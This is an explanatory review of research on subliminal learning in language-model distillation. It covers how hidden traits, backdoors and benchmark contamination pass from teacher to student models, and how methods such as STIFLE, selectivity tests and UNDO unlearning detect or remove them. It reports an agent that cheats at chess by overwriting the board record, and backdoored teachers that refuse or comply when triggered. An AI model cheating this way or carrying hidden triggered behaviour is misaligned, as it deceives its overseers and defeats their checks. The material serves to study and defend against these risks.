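The theorem also requires the student and teacher to start from the same weights. If they start from different weights, the student's outputs already differ from the teacher's for reasons unrelated to the trait, and the student's first update mostly reduces those differences. The update's inner product with *D* can then be positive or negative.

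The theorem also does not cover long training. The first step changes the student's weights, and *J* changes with them, so nothing guarantees that later steps still move the student toward the teacher. Zhang and Chen saw a practical consequence of this in small networks. As the teacher moved further from the starting point, its student at first learned more from it. Beyond a certain distance the student learned less, because many different settings of the weights could reproduce the same outputs.

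Researchers study longer training with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. It has one output for each digit and a few extra outputs with no meaning. Two copies of the network start from the same random weights. One copy, the teacher, learns to recognise digits in the usual way. The other, the student, learns only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise, so it never sees a digit or a label. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026), such students recognised 55% of digits on average, compared with about 10% for guessing. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

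That experiment also measured whether each training step pointed in a direction that would improve digit recognition. About 78% of the steps did, but the average cosine similarity was only 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The student learned through a very slight bias that persisted over many steps.

The improvement has to pass through the layers that both kinds of output share. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, calculated how a step that improves the match on the extra outputs changes the digit outputs. In the idealised case of a single step from shared weights, the change can't point away from the teacher's improvement on the task. This guarantee disappears over many steps, although part of the calculation still favours the task. They also showed that more extra outputs help because each one gives the student another view of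 the shared layers.

The student acquires less of the teacher's trait when the outputs it imitates are less revealing. Zhang and Chen trained networks on both digits and pictures of clothing, and taught the teacher to confuse trousers with sandals. The student imitated only the teacher's digit outputs on pictures of digits. Small networks of a type commonly used for images acquired practically none of the confusion, while a simple network with one narrow hidden layer acquired about 41% as much as its teacher. In the theorem's terms, the teacher's weights had changed, but *JD* was small for the outputs the student imitated.

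### Divergence tokens and steering vectors

The theorem does not show which parts of a list of numbers carry a teacher's preference for owls. Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found the signal in a small share of the tokens, called *divergence tokens*, where teachers with different biases would choose different next tokens. Students trained only on these tokens still acquired the trait, and skipping them in training weakened the effect, according to *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026). That paper also measured how much the teacher's bias changed the probability of each token. On average, the five most affected tokens in a sequence accounted for about 67% of the total change when the teacher preferred owls, and 71% when it tended to give malicious responses.

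But this doesn't explain why learning a few unusual numbers should make a model prefer owls. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on the model's *activations*, the numbers that its layers compute as it processes a text. A *steering vector* is a fixed set of numbers that pushes the model towards some behaviour when added to its activations. Blank and colleagues measured how the sentence about loving an animal shifted the teacher's activations on average. Adding that shift to the original model's activations, without the sentence, had much the same effect.

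When they removed the vector from the teacher's activations but left the system prompt in place, the teacher's numbers no longer transmitted the trait to students. Students that trained on ordinary teacher data developed a vector that closely matched the teacher's. Undoing this change in a student removed more than half of its preference for the animal.

The two explanations are compatible. At most points in a list, one number is clearly the most likely, and adding a small vector to the activations won't change which number the teacher writes. Where two numbers are almost equally likely, the vector can change the choice, so teachers with different vectors write different numbers. A student could memorise each of these choices separately, but learning the vector would account for all of them. In the original model, the vector that makes those numbers more likely also makes the model talk about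 owls, so the student learns both habits.

Steering vectors also connect the owl experiment with the theorem. The theorem is about a teacher whose weights have changed, and a system prompt doesn't change any weights. But if the prompt has roughly the same effect as adding a fixed vector inside the network, the teacher behaves as though the network itself had changed slightly.

Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals and found that a preference usually passed to the student model when its vector could steer the original model directly. For four animals, including frogs and rabbits, the vector did not steer the model, and the students did not acquire the preference. Feng and colleagues later transferred both the frog and rabbit preferences strongly in the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by using a smaller adapter and a better learning rate. A failed transfer is therefore weak evidence that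 a trait cannot pass to a student.

Students even learned vectors that Blank and colleagues had chosen at random. The students' activations shifted in the teacher's direction, but the students showed no recognisable trait. So a student can acquire a change from its teacher that no behavioural test would detect.

### Skills, conditional behaviour and cheating

A preference for owls is harmless, and a one-line prompt can produce it. The traits that worry safety researchers are more complicated. A model with a secret loyalty, for instance, would behave normally until it had a chance to help a particular person or government. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) used measurable stand-ins to test whether subliminal learning could transmit more complicated traits.

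| What the teacher could do | Comparison | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a random network (*R*²) | 0.27 (linear formula) | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| Count letters | 27.3% (original model) | 59.8% | 95.2% |
| Answer in French after a female name | 0.0% (male name or none) | 23.5% | 95.5% |
| Cheat at chess | 10.9% (original model) | 58.3% | nearly 100% |

In the first task, a model had to predict the outputs of a tiny neural network that turns four whole numbers into four others. Dubiński and colleagues gave the network 420 random weights, so no language model could have learned the skill beforehand. The teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn this skill. It then continued lists of words and answered everyday questions, and the researchers removed all digits and all words related to the task from its responses. A student trained on these responses reached an *R*² of 0.38, so its predictions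 accounted for 38% of the variation in the correct answers. A linear formula reached 0.27, so the student had learned more than a straight-line approximation. Before training, the model gave an answer in the right format only 0.1% of the time.

This result depended heavily on the kind of distillation. The student had learned from the teacher's probabilities for possible next words, with digits and number words removed. A student trained only on the text learned to reply with four numbers but did no better than always giving the average answer. The published result is also the best of three random networks. For the other two networks, the students reached 0.21 and 0.25, slightly below the linear formula in each case.

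Letter counting differed in both respects. The original model could already count letters, though badly, and the skill passed through text alone. The teacher answered 11,000 ordinary instructions, none of them about letters or spelling, and training on its answers raised the student's accuracy from 27.3% to 44.1%. A control student trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions scored 26.6%. The student reached 59.8% when both it and the teacher used adapters that changed only the attention layers, the parts of the network that combine information from different places in a text. Dubiński and colleagues acknowledge that developers don't normally restrict adapters this way.

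In the third experiment, the teacher had a harmless backdoor triggered by female names. It answered in French if a question contained one and in English otherwise. The students trained on about 90,000 number sequences, which contained neither names nor French, yet they learned both the behaviour and its trigger. They answered in French on 23.5% of questions with a female name, and never on questions with a male name or no name. For female names that the teacher had not trained on, the rate was 20.2%.

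The three students followed it 15.0%, 16.8% and 38.8% of the time. When adapters of the same rank covered more of the network's layers, the rate never exceeded 1.0%. The main result also relied on the teacher's probabilities. With text alone, a student needed 50 times as many sequences, and its rate reached 17.0% before ending at 8.5%. Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment and found no transfer to students whose weights could all be trained.

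In the last experiment, the model acted as an agent playing chess against a program too strong for it to beat honestly, so it could win only by cheating, for example by overwriting the record of the board. The teacher, which the researchers had steered towards cheating, tried to cheat in nearly every game. Its students trained only on its probabilities for the next number in number sequences, but they attempted to cheat in 58.3% of games and won 43.2%. Students of an unsteered teacher, or of teachers steered in random directions, cheated in at most 7.3% of games, so training on numbers does not by itself make a model cheat. Each student played only 64 games, so the rates are rough, but all three students of the cheating teacher cheated in at least half of their games.

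Dubiński and colleagues also checked whether a steering vector could account for the new skills. They trained a vector directly on the random-network task, and it did as well as the student, with an *R*² of 0.39. But when they added 0.5 to every input, the vector's score fell to 0.11, while the student scored 0.29. On letter counting, the best vector reached 48.8%, but it failed completely on counts higher than any in its training data, while the student got 11.1% of these right. A single vector added at one layer may explain how a student picks up a love of owls, but it doesn't seem to explain everything that distillation can pass on.

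These experiments show that such transfers are possible. Dubiński and colleagues did not set out to measure how common they are in practice, and they chose settings in which the effect was strong. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues measured how the amount of transfer depends on the strength of the teacher's trait. They steered two teachers towards undesirable behaviour to varying degrees and distilled students from them using only benign data. With Qwen2.5, the transfer ratio increased steadily with the strength of the steering and reached 0.61. With Llama-2, it rose sharply once the steering passed a threshold, to between 0.25 and 0.32. A developer could not assume from these results that a weak trait in the teacher would fail to transfer.

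### Teachers from another model family

Subliminal learning usually requires the teacher and student to share a base model. Cloud and colleagues found that numbers written by GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, transmitted traits to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not to a student based on Qwen2.5. Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern with letter counting. A student based on Nemotron, a different model family, scored 9.5% after training on the Qwen teacher's answers, compared with 9.3% for its control. Direct training raised the student's accuracy to 80.9%, so it was able to learn the task.

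Steering vectors offer a reason for this. Different models represent the same idea with different patterns of activation, so numbers that reflect one model's cat vector are not specially related to another's. When Blank and colleagues steered the model OLMo towards a trait using OLMo's own vector for it, OLMo became worse at predicting the numbers that a Qwen teacher with the same trait had written.

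GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o are an exception, as they passed traits to each other. Cloud and colleagues think this is because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. The abstract in *Nature* therefore refers to base models that are the same or "behaviourally matched". Two products with different names may be similar enough for traits to pass between them, and outsiders may not know this unless the developer publishes where the models came from.

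Traits can also pass between unrelated models to a small extent. Feng and colleagues trained a Llama student on a million lists from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The student named the cat in a few per cent of its answers, having never done so in 1,000 answers before training. A Qwen student trained on the same data did so in 57% to 80%. *Phantom Transfer* (2026), by Draganov and colleagues, reported a trait that passed between model families even though the data had been filtered. According to Feng and colleagues, later work attributes this to subtle traces of meaning that remained in the text.

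A developer can reduce the risk by distilling from a teacher in a different model family from the student, but this is often inconvenient. A company improving its own models usually uses its earlier models as teachers, and these may share a base with the student. If the company instead picks a student from another family, it imports that family's base model along with any hidden behaviour it has. Training a student from fresh random weights would avoid both problems but cost much more.

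### Looking for a trait without knowing what it is

A student's weights may reveal a trait that its training data do not show. Amjith and colleagues developed a *weight lens*, which translates the changes in a trained student's weights into a list of the words that those changes make more likely. It identified the trait of nearly every student they tested, and it needs only the weights of the student and its base model. Each trait was something that a single word can name, such as an animal, a colour or a pattern. A conditional rule or a tendency to cheat might be harder to recognise from a list of words.

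Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, propose a method called STIFLE that compares several students. The same teacher writes data for several tasks, such as writing code and summarising news, and the developer fine-tunes a separate copy of the base model on each task's data. Each copy should learn a different mixture of skills, but if the teacher has a trait that affects everything it writes, all the copies should acquire about the same amount of it. STIFLE therefore looks for the change in the weights that is most consistent across the copies.

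STIFLE calculates *S*⁻¹Δ̄, where Δ̄ is the average change in the weights and *S* is the covariance matrix of the changes across copies. The average alone would mostly reflect the skills, because they usually change the weights more than the trait does. If the trait and the skills vary independently, multiplying by *S*⁻¹ divides the average change in each direction by the variance in that direction, so a change that is inconsistent between copies contributes little to the result, even if it is large.

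Suppose that three copies change by 1.05, 0.90 and 1.05 in the direction of the trait, and by 2, 5 and 8 in the direction of a skill. The average change is 1 for the trait and 5 for the skill, and the variances are 0.005 and 6. Dividing each average by its variance gives 200 for the trait and about 0.8 for the skill, so the estimate now points almost entirely towards the trait.

Egan and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with small adapters. System prompts gave the teachers a preference for one animal, and the ten tasks included continuing lists of numbers or minerals, writing code and summarising news articles. For each task, the researchers estimated the trait from the other nine and then subtracted it from the student's weights. They report that in all cases they could remove the learned preference and still maintain performance on the task. (They did not measure performance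 on the code task.)

To discover an unknown trait, a developer can exaggerate the estimated direction instead of removing it. In one demonstration, the student then mentioned the animal even when asked unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is. A reader could notice this without knowing which animal to look for. Changes this large also ruined the student's performance on its task, so the exaggerated model is useful only for inspection.

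STIFLE always produces a direction, even when there is no trait to find, so someone has to work out what the direction means. It also requires a teacher that writes data for several different tasks. Egan and colleagues argue that a trait that passes to the student too unevenly for STIFLE to find is less dangerous, because the student won't show it reliably. That is reasonable for a preference or a general attitude, but a backdoor can do serious harm even if it appears only in rare situations. They have not yet tested STIFLE on backdoors.

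## Distillation from a teacher with a backdoor

A teacher with a backdoor may never show the hidden behaviour during distillation if the developer's prompts never contain the trigger. One might therefore expect the student to learn only the normal answers.

De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, tested whether distillation passes on six existing backdoors in Meta's Llama 2. Each backdoor made the model more willing to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. With the trigger, five of the models answered about a fifth of the requests on average, and the sixth answered 93%. The researchers used each model as the teacher for a clean copy of Llama 2, with a popular collection of instructions in which the triggers were rare or absent. The students answered between 0.7% and 5.7% of the harmful requests with the trigger and between 1.3% and 4.3% without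 it, so very little of the backdoors had passed to them.

A teacher that responds to its trigger only a fifth of the time has little backdoor behaviour to pass on, so the sixth model is the best test. Its student answered 2.0% of the requests. But that teacher also answered 12.7% of harmful requests without the trigger, which a developer would probably have noticed. All six backdoors came from earlier work that did not address distillation. De Muri and colleagues showed that a supplier who plans for distillation can build a teacher whose hidden behaviour survives it, and *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) showed the same.

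### Text and probabilities

How much a student can learn about its teacher depends on the kind of distillation. Suppose the teacher has written the first part of an answer. Let *t*(*v*) be the probability that it gives to *v* as the next token, and *s*(*v*) the student's probability for the same token. In text distillation, the teacher picks one token *w* at random according to its probabilities, and training reduces the loss

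−log *s*(*w*).

In probability distillation, training reduces

−Σ *t*(*v*) log *s*(*v*),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary or, in practice, over the tokens to which the teacher gives the highest probabilities.

The second loss is the average of the first over all the tokens the teacher might have picked, so with unlimited text the two methods would teach the student the same thing. A limited sample may contain no example of something the teacher rarely writes. Suppose a backdoor has raised the chance that the teacher opens an ordinary answer with a refusal from one in a million to one in 10,000. A sample of 3,000 answers then has a 74% chance of containing no refusal. In that case the text holds no direct sign of the change, although the teacher's probabilities show it at the start of every answer.

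The teacher's probabilities, or *soft labels*, can also carry information about inputs that the student never sees. *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) splits a teacher's training set in two, trains a student on the teacher's soft labels for one part, and tests it on the other. It reports that the soft labels can leak what the teacher had learned about the held-out part.

Liang and colleagues measured how often planted content appears in a teacher's text. When models with conventional backdoors and other planted content answered ordinary queries, fewer than 0.1% of the answers contained any of it, because people rarely ask about the subjects concerned. In collections of up to 3.2 million queries, at most 0.24% were related to those subjects. Planting more content in the teacher does not raise this share, because the developer chooses the queries.

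### Benchmark answers and a refusal backdoor

In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) directly compared text distillation with probability distillation. They used one teacher from the Qwen family and one from the Gemma family, and each taught a student of its own size and a smaller one. They ran each kind of distillation on 3,000 ordinary questions and on 3,000 lists of numbers, which made four channels.

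In the first experiment, the teachers had trained on questions from a benchmark, either GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, or ARC-Challenge, an easier science test. The teachers' training data included the students' test questions for GPQA but not for ARC-Challenge. The distillation data contained no questions from either benchmark, but the students' scores still rose. Distillation through text raised GPQA scores by an average of 3.2 points with lists of numbers and 4.8 points with ordinary questions. On ARC-Challenge, the average gains were 2.4 and 3.2 points. Probability distillation did no better overall.

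Some of these gains are less impressive than they look. The GPQA test has 198 questions, so 3.2 points is about six more correct answers. The researchers also gave the smallest Qwen student lists of numbers from a teacher that had not trained on the benchmark. The student's GPQA score rose by 2.0 points, compared with 3.5 points when it learned from the benchmark-trained teacher, a difference of three questions. The evidence from ARC-Challenge is stronger. The same student scored 56.3% after learning from the benchmark-trained teacher's numbers and 47.4% after learning from the other teacher's. The Gemma students hardly improved on ARC-Challenge, but their teacher's own score had fallen from 89.4% to 88.6% after it trained on that benchmark.

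Part of a student's benchmark score can therefore come from a teacher that was trained on the test questions. Searching the student's training data for those questions would not reveal this.

In the second experiment, the teachers had a backdoor that made them refuse ordinary requests at least 98.5% of the time when the trigger was present. Mansurov and colleagues tried four triggers, and the table gives the results for the one that passed most readily to the students.

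| Refusals with the trigger present | Before distillation | Text, numbers | Text, questions | Probabilities, numbers | Probabilities, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, same size as teacher | 0.0% | 0.5% | 3.0% | 9.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen, smaller | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.5% | 19.0% |
| Gemma, same size as teacher | 1.5% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 85.5% |
| Gemma, smaller | 1.5% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 2.5% | 56.5% |
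| Average | 0.8% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 5.0% | 57.5% |

After text distillation, the students' average refusal rate stayed near its starting level for every trigger. After probability distillation on ordinary questions, they refused 57.5% of the time on average with the trigger in the table, although none of their training examples showed the backdoor in action. That trigger follows the method De Muri and colleagues developed to make backdoors survive distillation, so 57.5% is not typical of backdoors in general. The other three triggers averaged 22% after the same kind of distillation.

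The researchers attribute the contrast to how widely each kind of training changes the teacher's predictions. Learning a benchmark shifts them in many contexts, so even unrelated text carries traces of that training. A backdoor leaves them almost unchanged when the trigger is absent, and a single sampled answer is unlikely to show the small shift that remains. Students of the teacher's own size, which had also started from the same weights, inherited the most, as would be expected from subliminal learning.

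The teachers always refused with the same sentence, but a test that looked only for that sentence in the students' answers would have missed the whole effect. A search found it in none of them, even where another language model, acting as judge, counted 85.5% as refusals, because the students worded their refusals differently. Some refusals cited the trigger itself as the problem, describing it as an apparent typing error or as invalid in a database query. Such a reply is easy to mistake for sensible caution about a faulty request.

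Text distillation may also have had an effect too small to change the answers. Mansurov and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the teacher's refusal sentence when the trigger was present, averaged over the four triggers. For the larger Gemma student, the geometric mean of the sentence's token probabilities was about 0.04 before distillation, 0.25 after text distillation on ordinary questions and 0.56 after probability distillation. They did not report this measurement for students of a clean teacher, so ordinary training on questions and answers may account for part of the rise.

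Most of these results come from a single training run. The researchers also compared prompts containing the trigger with unmodified prompts only, so the comparison cannot distinguish a student that learned the trigger from one that refuses whenever a prompt contains something odd.

### Selectivity

Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, separated these two possibilities. They built backdoored teachers from three model families, Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, and distilled each into a smaller model of the same family. The trigger was a short, rare string, and it made the teachers refuse ordinary requests. The researchers tested every model on the same instructions with the trigger, with each of six other strings of the same length, and with nothing added. They then calculated the model's *selectivity*,

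*S* = *A* − *C*,

where *A* is the share of prompts with the trigger that the model refuses in the teacher's exact words, and *C* is the average share for the six other strings. A model that refuses only for the trigger has a selectivity of 1. At zero, the trigger has no more effect than any other odd string.

For example, one group of Qwen teachers learned the backdoor with the trigger at random places in the prompt. They refused 96% of prompts with the trigger and 51% of prompts with another string, so their selectivity was 0.96 − 0.51 = 0.45. The attack success rate of 96% leaves out the refusals of prompts with the other string. Their students refused 16% of prompts with the trigger and 19% of prompts with the other string, a selectivity of −0.03. The students refused somewhat more often than before, but they had not learned the trigger.

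Selectivity can also fall because a backdoor has become broader. In the Gemma models with a randomly placed trigger, it fell from 0.86 in the teachers to 0.54 in the students. The students still refused 79% of prompts with the trigger, but their refusal rate for prompts with other strings rose from 14% to 26%. Readers therefore need both rates as well as the difference between them.

### Learning the backdoor without the teacher

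In this study, 150 of the 3,000 distillation prompts contained the trigger, so the students could have learned the backdoor from those examples and not from anything particular to the teacher. To test this, Sumit and colleagues trained more students on the same prompts without a teacher. These students received the fixed refusal as the answer to the 150 prompts with the trigger and human-written answers to the other 2,850.

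| Selectivity | Teacher | Distilled student | Student without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, trigger at the end | 0.005 | 0.513 | 0.013 |
| Llama, trigger at the end | 0.294 | 0.910 | 0.886 |
| Gemma, trigger at the end | 0.866 | 0.805 | 0.771 |
| Qwen, trigger at a random place | 0.450 | −0.026 | −0.012 |
| Llama, trigger at a random place | 0.612 | 0.190 | 0.030 |
| Gemma, trigger at a random place | 0.858 | 0.537 | 0.098 |

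When the trigger always came at the end of the prompt, the Llama and Gemma students learned it almost as well without a teacher. The Llama teachers also responded to many other strings, with selectivities between 0.09 and 0.61, but all three of their students learned a more precise backdoor, with selectivities near 0.91. A developer who replaced the teacher but kept the same 3,000 prompts and let someone else supply the answers would still have produced a backdoored model.

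The Qwen student, the smallest of the three at half a billion weights, did need the teacher. Students trained only on the teacher's text reached a selectivity of 0.398, so most of the benefit came from the text. These students and those without a teacher were trained to give the same refusal to the 150 prompts, so the difference must come from the 2,850 clean answers. Sumit and colleagues suggest that the teacher's style is easier for a model of the same family to learn than human writing, which leaves more capacity for the few unusual examples. If so, a teacher can help a student learn a backdoor without passing on any information about it. They have not tested this explanation by rewriting the human answers in the teacher's style.

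The teacher made more difference when the trigger appeared at random places, raising the selectivity of the Gemma students from 0.098 to 0.537. One explanation is that the trigger is harder to pick out without help when it appears in 150 different contexts than when it always comes last and is a consistent signal.

The prompts also determined where in a prompt the trigger worked on the students. Gemma teachers that had learned the trigger at the end of the prompt refused between 44% and 89% of the time when it was in the middle. Their students refused only 10% to 14% of the time with the trigger in the middle, but 85% to 88% with it at the end. A tester who put the trigger only in the middle would have concluded that distillation had removed most of the backdoor.

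These tests require knowing the trigger, and a developer who suspects nothing would not know it. A benchmark would not help either, since the Gemma students scored about the same whether or not their prompts had included the trigger. The teacher's text is more revealing, because in this experiment it contained the same refusal to harmless requests nearly 150 times, which a developer could find by counting repeated answers.

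When Sumit and colleagues removed the trigger from the prompts altogether, selectivity was within 0.004 of zero in every family. Mansurov and colleagues found that students did inherit backdoors from prompts without the trigger, but the two results may not conflict. Sumit and colleagues counted only refusals in the teacher's exact words, and by that measure Mansurov and colleagues also found no inheritance. The students in Sumit and colleagues' study might have refused in other words, which would not have been counted. Those students were also all smaller than their teachers, a difference that weakened inheritance in Mansurov and colleagues' study.

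### When the student writes the answers

In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes an answer to each prompt and the teacher gives its probabilities for every token. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The method is popular for improving small models because the student learns from its own mistakes. However, the teacher writes no text that a developer could read.

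Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, compared on-policy distillation with the older methods, using a Llama 3.2 teacher and a student of the same size. The trigger appeared in 2% of the prompts. The students' attack success rate was 56.7% after text distillation, 61.7% after ordinary probability distillation and 89.2% after on-policy distillation. Text distillation offered little protection when the prompts contained the trigger, because the teacher's answers then displayed the hidden behaviour.

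Reading the student's answers during on-policy training would not have stopped the transfer. Even when Fu and colleagues removed every harmful answer before the teacher scored the rest, the student still acquired the backdoor through the teacher's probabilities for the harmless answers. The transfer was stronger when a larger share of the prompts contained the trigger.

Their defence looks for the trigger's effect on those probabilities. It rewords unusual parts of each prompt and compares the teacher's probabilities for the two versions. If the probabilities differ too much, the student learns from the reworded version. This reduced the attack success rate from 89.2% to 15.0%, while further fine-tuning on clean data reduced it only to 55.0%. The developer need not know the trigger, but the method assumes that it consists of words rare in ordinary text.

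Developers may even choose a backdoored teacher for its good behaviour. In *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?*, Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026) used teachers that reliably refused harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Distillation made the students safer on ordinary tests, and students the same size as their teacher answered fewer than 5% of harmful requests. When 3% of the distillation prompts contained the trigger, these same students answered about 50% or 67% of harmful requests that included it, depending on their size.

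Testing early in training could also miss the backdoor. In one run with ten triggered prompts, the attack success rate was near zero after eight passes through the data but reached 67% after sixteen. Luo and colleagues tried limiting how strongly any one token could influence the student, which delayed the backdoor in several settings but did not reliably prevent it. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that their experiment combines a compromised teacher with compromised prompts, so it is not evidence that backdoors arise when both are clean.

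### Back to the number sequences

Dubiński and colleagues' backdoor, which makes a model answer in French, passed from teacher to student through lists of numbers alone. Their rate of 23.5% when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities fits the other results fairly well. Mansurov and colleagues' students, trained on the teacher's probabilities for number lists, averaged 9.9% across all four triggers, and one reached 35%.

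The two studies' results differ more when students train on text. Mansurov and colleagues found no sign of the backdoor in their students' answers, while Dubiński and colleagues' French-answering backdoor still passed weakly to the student. The amount of data is a likely reason. Mansurov and colleagues trained their students on 3,000 lists, three times over. Dubiński and colleagues used 4.5 million lists, and their student first responded in French to a prompt with a female name after about 3.4 million training examples. If sampled text is a noisy version of the teacher's probabilities, a student should need a lot of it to pick up a faint signal. Dubiński and colleagues also used a small adapter, while Mansurov and colleagues changed all the students' weights, which seems to make subliminal learning harder.

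Text distillation on a few thousand prompts that the developer chose is therefore a fairly good barrier against a backdoor with a rare trigger, but the evidence does not cover distillation on millions of prompts. Dubiński and colleagues expect companies to distill on much larger and more varied data sets than theirs. They think this could strengthen the transfer, but they have not tested it.

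## Distillation into a fresh network

Most of the students described so far began as trained models, often as copies of the teacher's own base model. A student that begins with random weights has learned nothing, so it can learn from the teacher only through the teacher's outputs. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025), a paper on machine unlearning, provides the strongest evidence that some of what the teacher contains does not transfer this way.

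### Two students with the same behaviour

Lee and colleagues trained a language model with 100 million weights on English and Korean text, and treated Korean as an unwanted capability. They trained a second model, the *oracle*, on English alone to show how a model that had never learned Korean would behave. They trained two student models to reproduce the oracle's probabilities on text in both languages. One student started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights.

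Both students ended up with almost the same outputs as the oracle, so a test of their Korean could not have told them apart. The researchers then fine-tuned the students and the oracle on about 8 million tokens of Korean, trying ten learning rates and keeping the best result at each point to measure the fastest recovery. The student that started from the bilingual model recovered its Korean quickly, while the one that started from random weights recovered about as slowly as the oracle. The same thing happened with models of 300 million weights that were supposed to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division.

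The first student had learned to behave as if it couldn't use Korean, but its weights still held most of the structure that Korean depends on, and a little fine-tuning restored the ability. This is a problem for anyone who adopts a model based on its behaviour and then trains it further, because two models can pass the same tests and still respond very differently to that training.

### Suppressing first, then distilling

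An oracle is no use in practice, because a developer able to train one would deploy it. Lee and colleagues therefore made their teachers with three ordinary unlearning methods, which take little compute but only suppress a capability. Gradient difference trains the model to predict the unwanted data badly and everything else well. Maximum entropy trains it to spread its probability evenly over all tokens on unwanted data. RMU disrupts the activations in some of the model's layers on unwanted data and is designed to leave them unchanged on other data.

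Maximum entropy gave a good trade-off in both settings. In the bilingual model, unlearning lowered the typical probability of the correct next token in Korean from about 1 in 32 to about 1 in 238,000, which is close to guessing at random from the whole vocabulary. In English, the probability fell only from 1 in 139 to 1 in 147. In the arithmetic model, accuracy on multiplication and division fell from 87% to 1%, while accuracy on addition and subtraction fell by eight percentage points.

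The researchers then distilled each suppressed model into a student with random weights, using the original pre-training text. The students resisted recovery better than their teachers did, and some came close to a model trained from scratch on filtered data. Distillation worked least well with RMU in the arithmetic setting, where RMU had suppressed multiplication and division poorly and its student recovered them quickly.

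A post of the same name on the Alignment Forum, by the same researchers, describes another failure. They suppressed a small model's ability to tell stories involving trees and distilled the model into a small student, which then easily recovered the ability. Even when a model no longer displays a capability, its output probabilities can contain enough information for a student to rebuild that capability. The post also discusses filtering the distillation text instead of suppressing the teacher. Suppose a company has data centres in two cities, and a developer deletes every sentence that mentions the first city. At the end of a harmless sentence about the second city, the teacher still gives a high probability to the first city's name.

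### Partly erasing a network

Training a student from random weights costs about as much as pre-training did in these experiments. Lee and colleagues looked for a cheaper compromise, which they call UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs). It starts the student from a damaged copy of the suppressed model. If *θ* is one of that model's weights, the student's starting weight is

*θ*′ = (1 − *α*)*θ* + *αβN*,

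where *N* is a random number of the kind that developers use to initialise a new network. The fraction *α* controls how much of the old weight disappears, and *β* scales the noise. With *α* = 0 the student is an exact copy of the teacher, and with *α* = 1 and *β* = 1 it is a new random network. The suppressed model then teaches the damaged copy until the copy reaches 95% of its teacher's performance on the wanted tasks, or has gone through the pre-training data once.

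For example, take a weight of 0.50, a random number of 0.20, *α* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.1. The new weight is 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.212. Almost all of the change comes from shrinking the old weight rather than adding noise. This fits the experiments, in which *α* mattered much more than *β*.

To measure robustness, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the unwanted data and compared how much it recovered. A score of 0 means UNDO did no better than unlearning alone, and 1 means it did as well as retraining on filtered data. In the language setting, robustness rose roughly linearly with compute. At the strongest setting, UNDO matched retraining with 60% to 80% of the compute, and it needed labels for only 0.01% of the pre-training data.

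One commenter on the post found this underwhelming, because even a robustness of 0.5 took about 30% of the compute needed for retraining. The researchers replied that their recovery test was very severe, and that even the oracle reached 50% performance under it in the arithmetic setting. They added that many companies distill their models anyway, so unlearning first may require little extra compute. The commenter also questioned whether the method saves much labeling, because a developer could label a little data, train a classifier on it and let the classifier label the rest.

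### Hazardous knowledge and larger models

Lee and colleagues also tried UNDO on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a set of questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. They used Gemma-2-2B, an existing Google model with about 2 billion weights. UNDO made unlearning with both maximum entropy and RMU harder to reverse in both subjects, but it also reduced the model's general ability. Accuracy on MMLU, a general test of knowledge, fell from 55% to 49%. Other methods offered a similar balance between robustness and general ability, so UNDO lost the clear advantage it had in the smaller experiments.

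The researchers blame too little training. Their model had learned from 2 trillion tokens, but they could distill on only 300 million, or 0.015% as many. They therefore used a mild setting, *α* = 0.25 with no noise. When they raised *α* to 0.6, the value that had worked well for Korean, the model's MMLU score never rose above 25%, the score expected from guessing among four answers. In the language experiment, recovering from that much damage had taken about 35% of the pre-training data. A large company could afford to distill on that share of the data, but nobody seems to have published a replication of UNDO on a larger model.

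The closest work at larger scale changes the original training. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added small modules to a network and steered what it learned about subjects such as virology into them. Deleting a module removed most of the corresponding capability, and fine-tuning restored it less easily than after ordinary unlearning. In models of 50 million to 5 billion weights, the method gave results close to those of training on filtered data. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used a similar technique and found that it works better than filtering when some of the labels are wrong.

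Filtering has also become more attractive. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual medical tokens from the pre-training data instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text about as poorly as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. The effect grew with model size, and the classifiers that chose the tokens needed only a small fraction of the compute used for training. These results weaken the case for UNDO when a developer controls pre-training, but filtering does not help someone who starts from a finished model.

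### Whether removal has to be expensive

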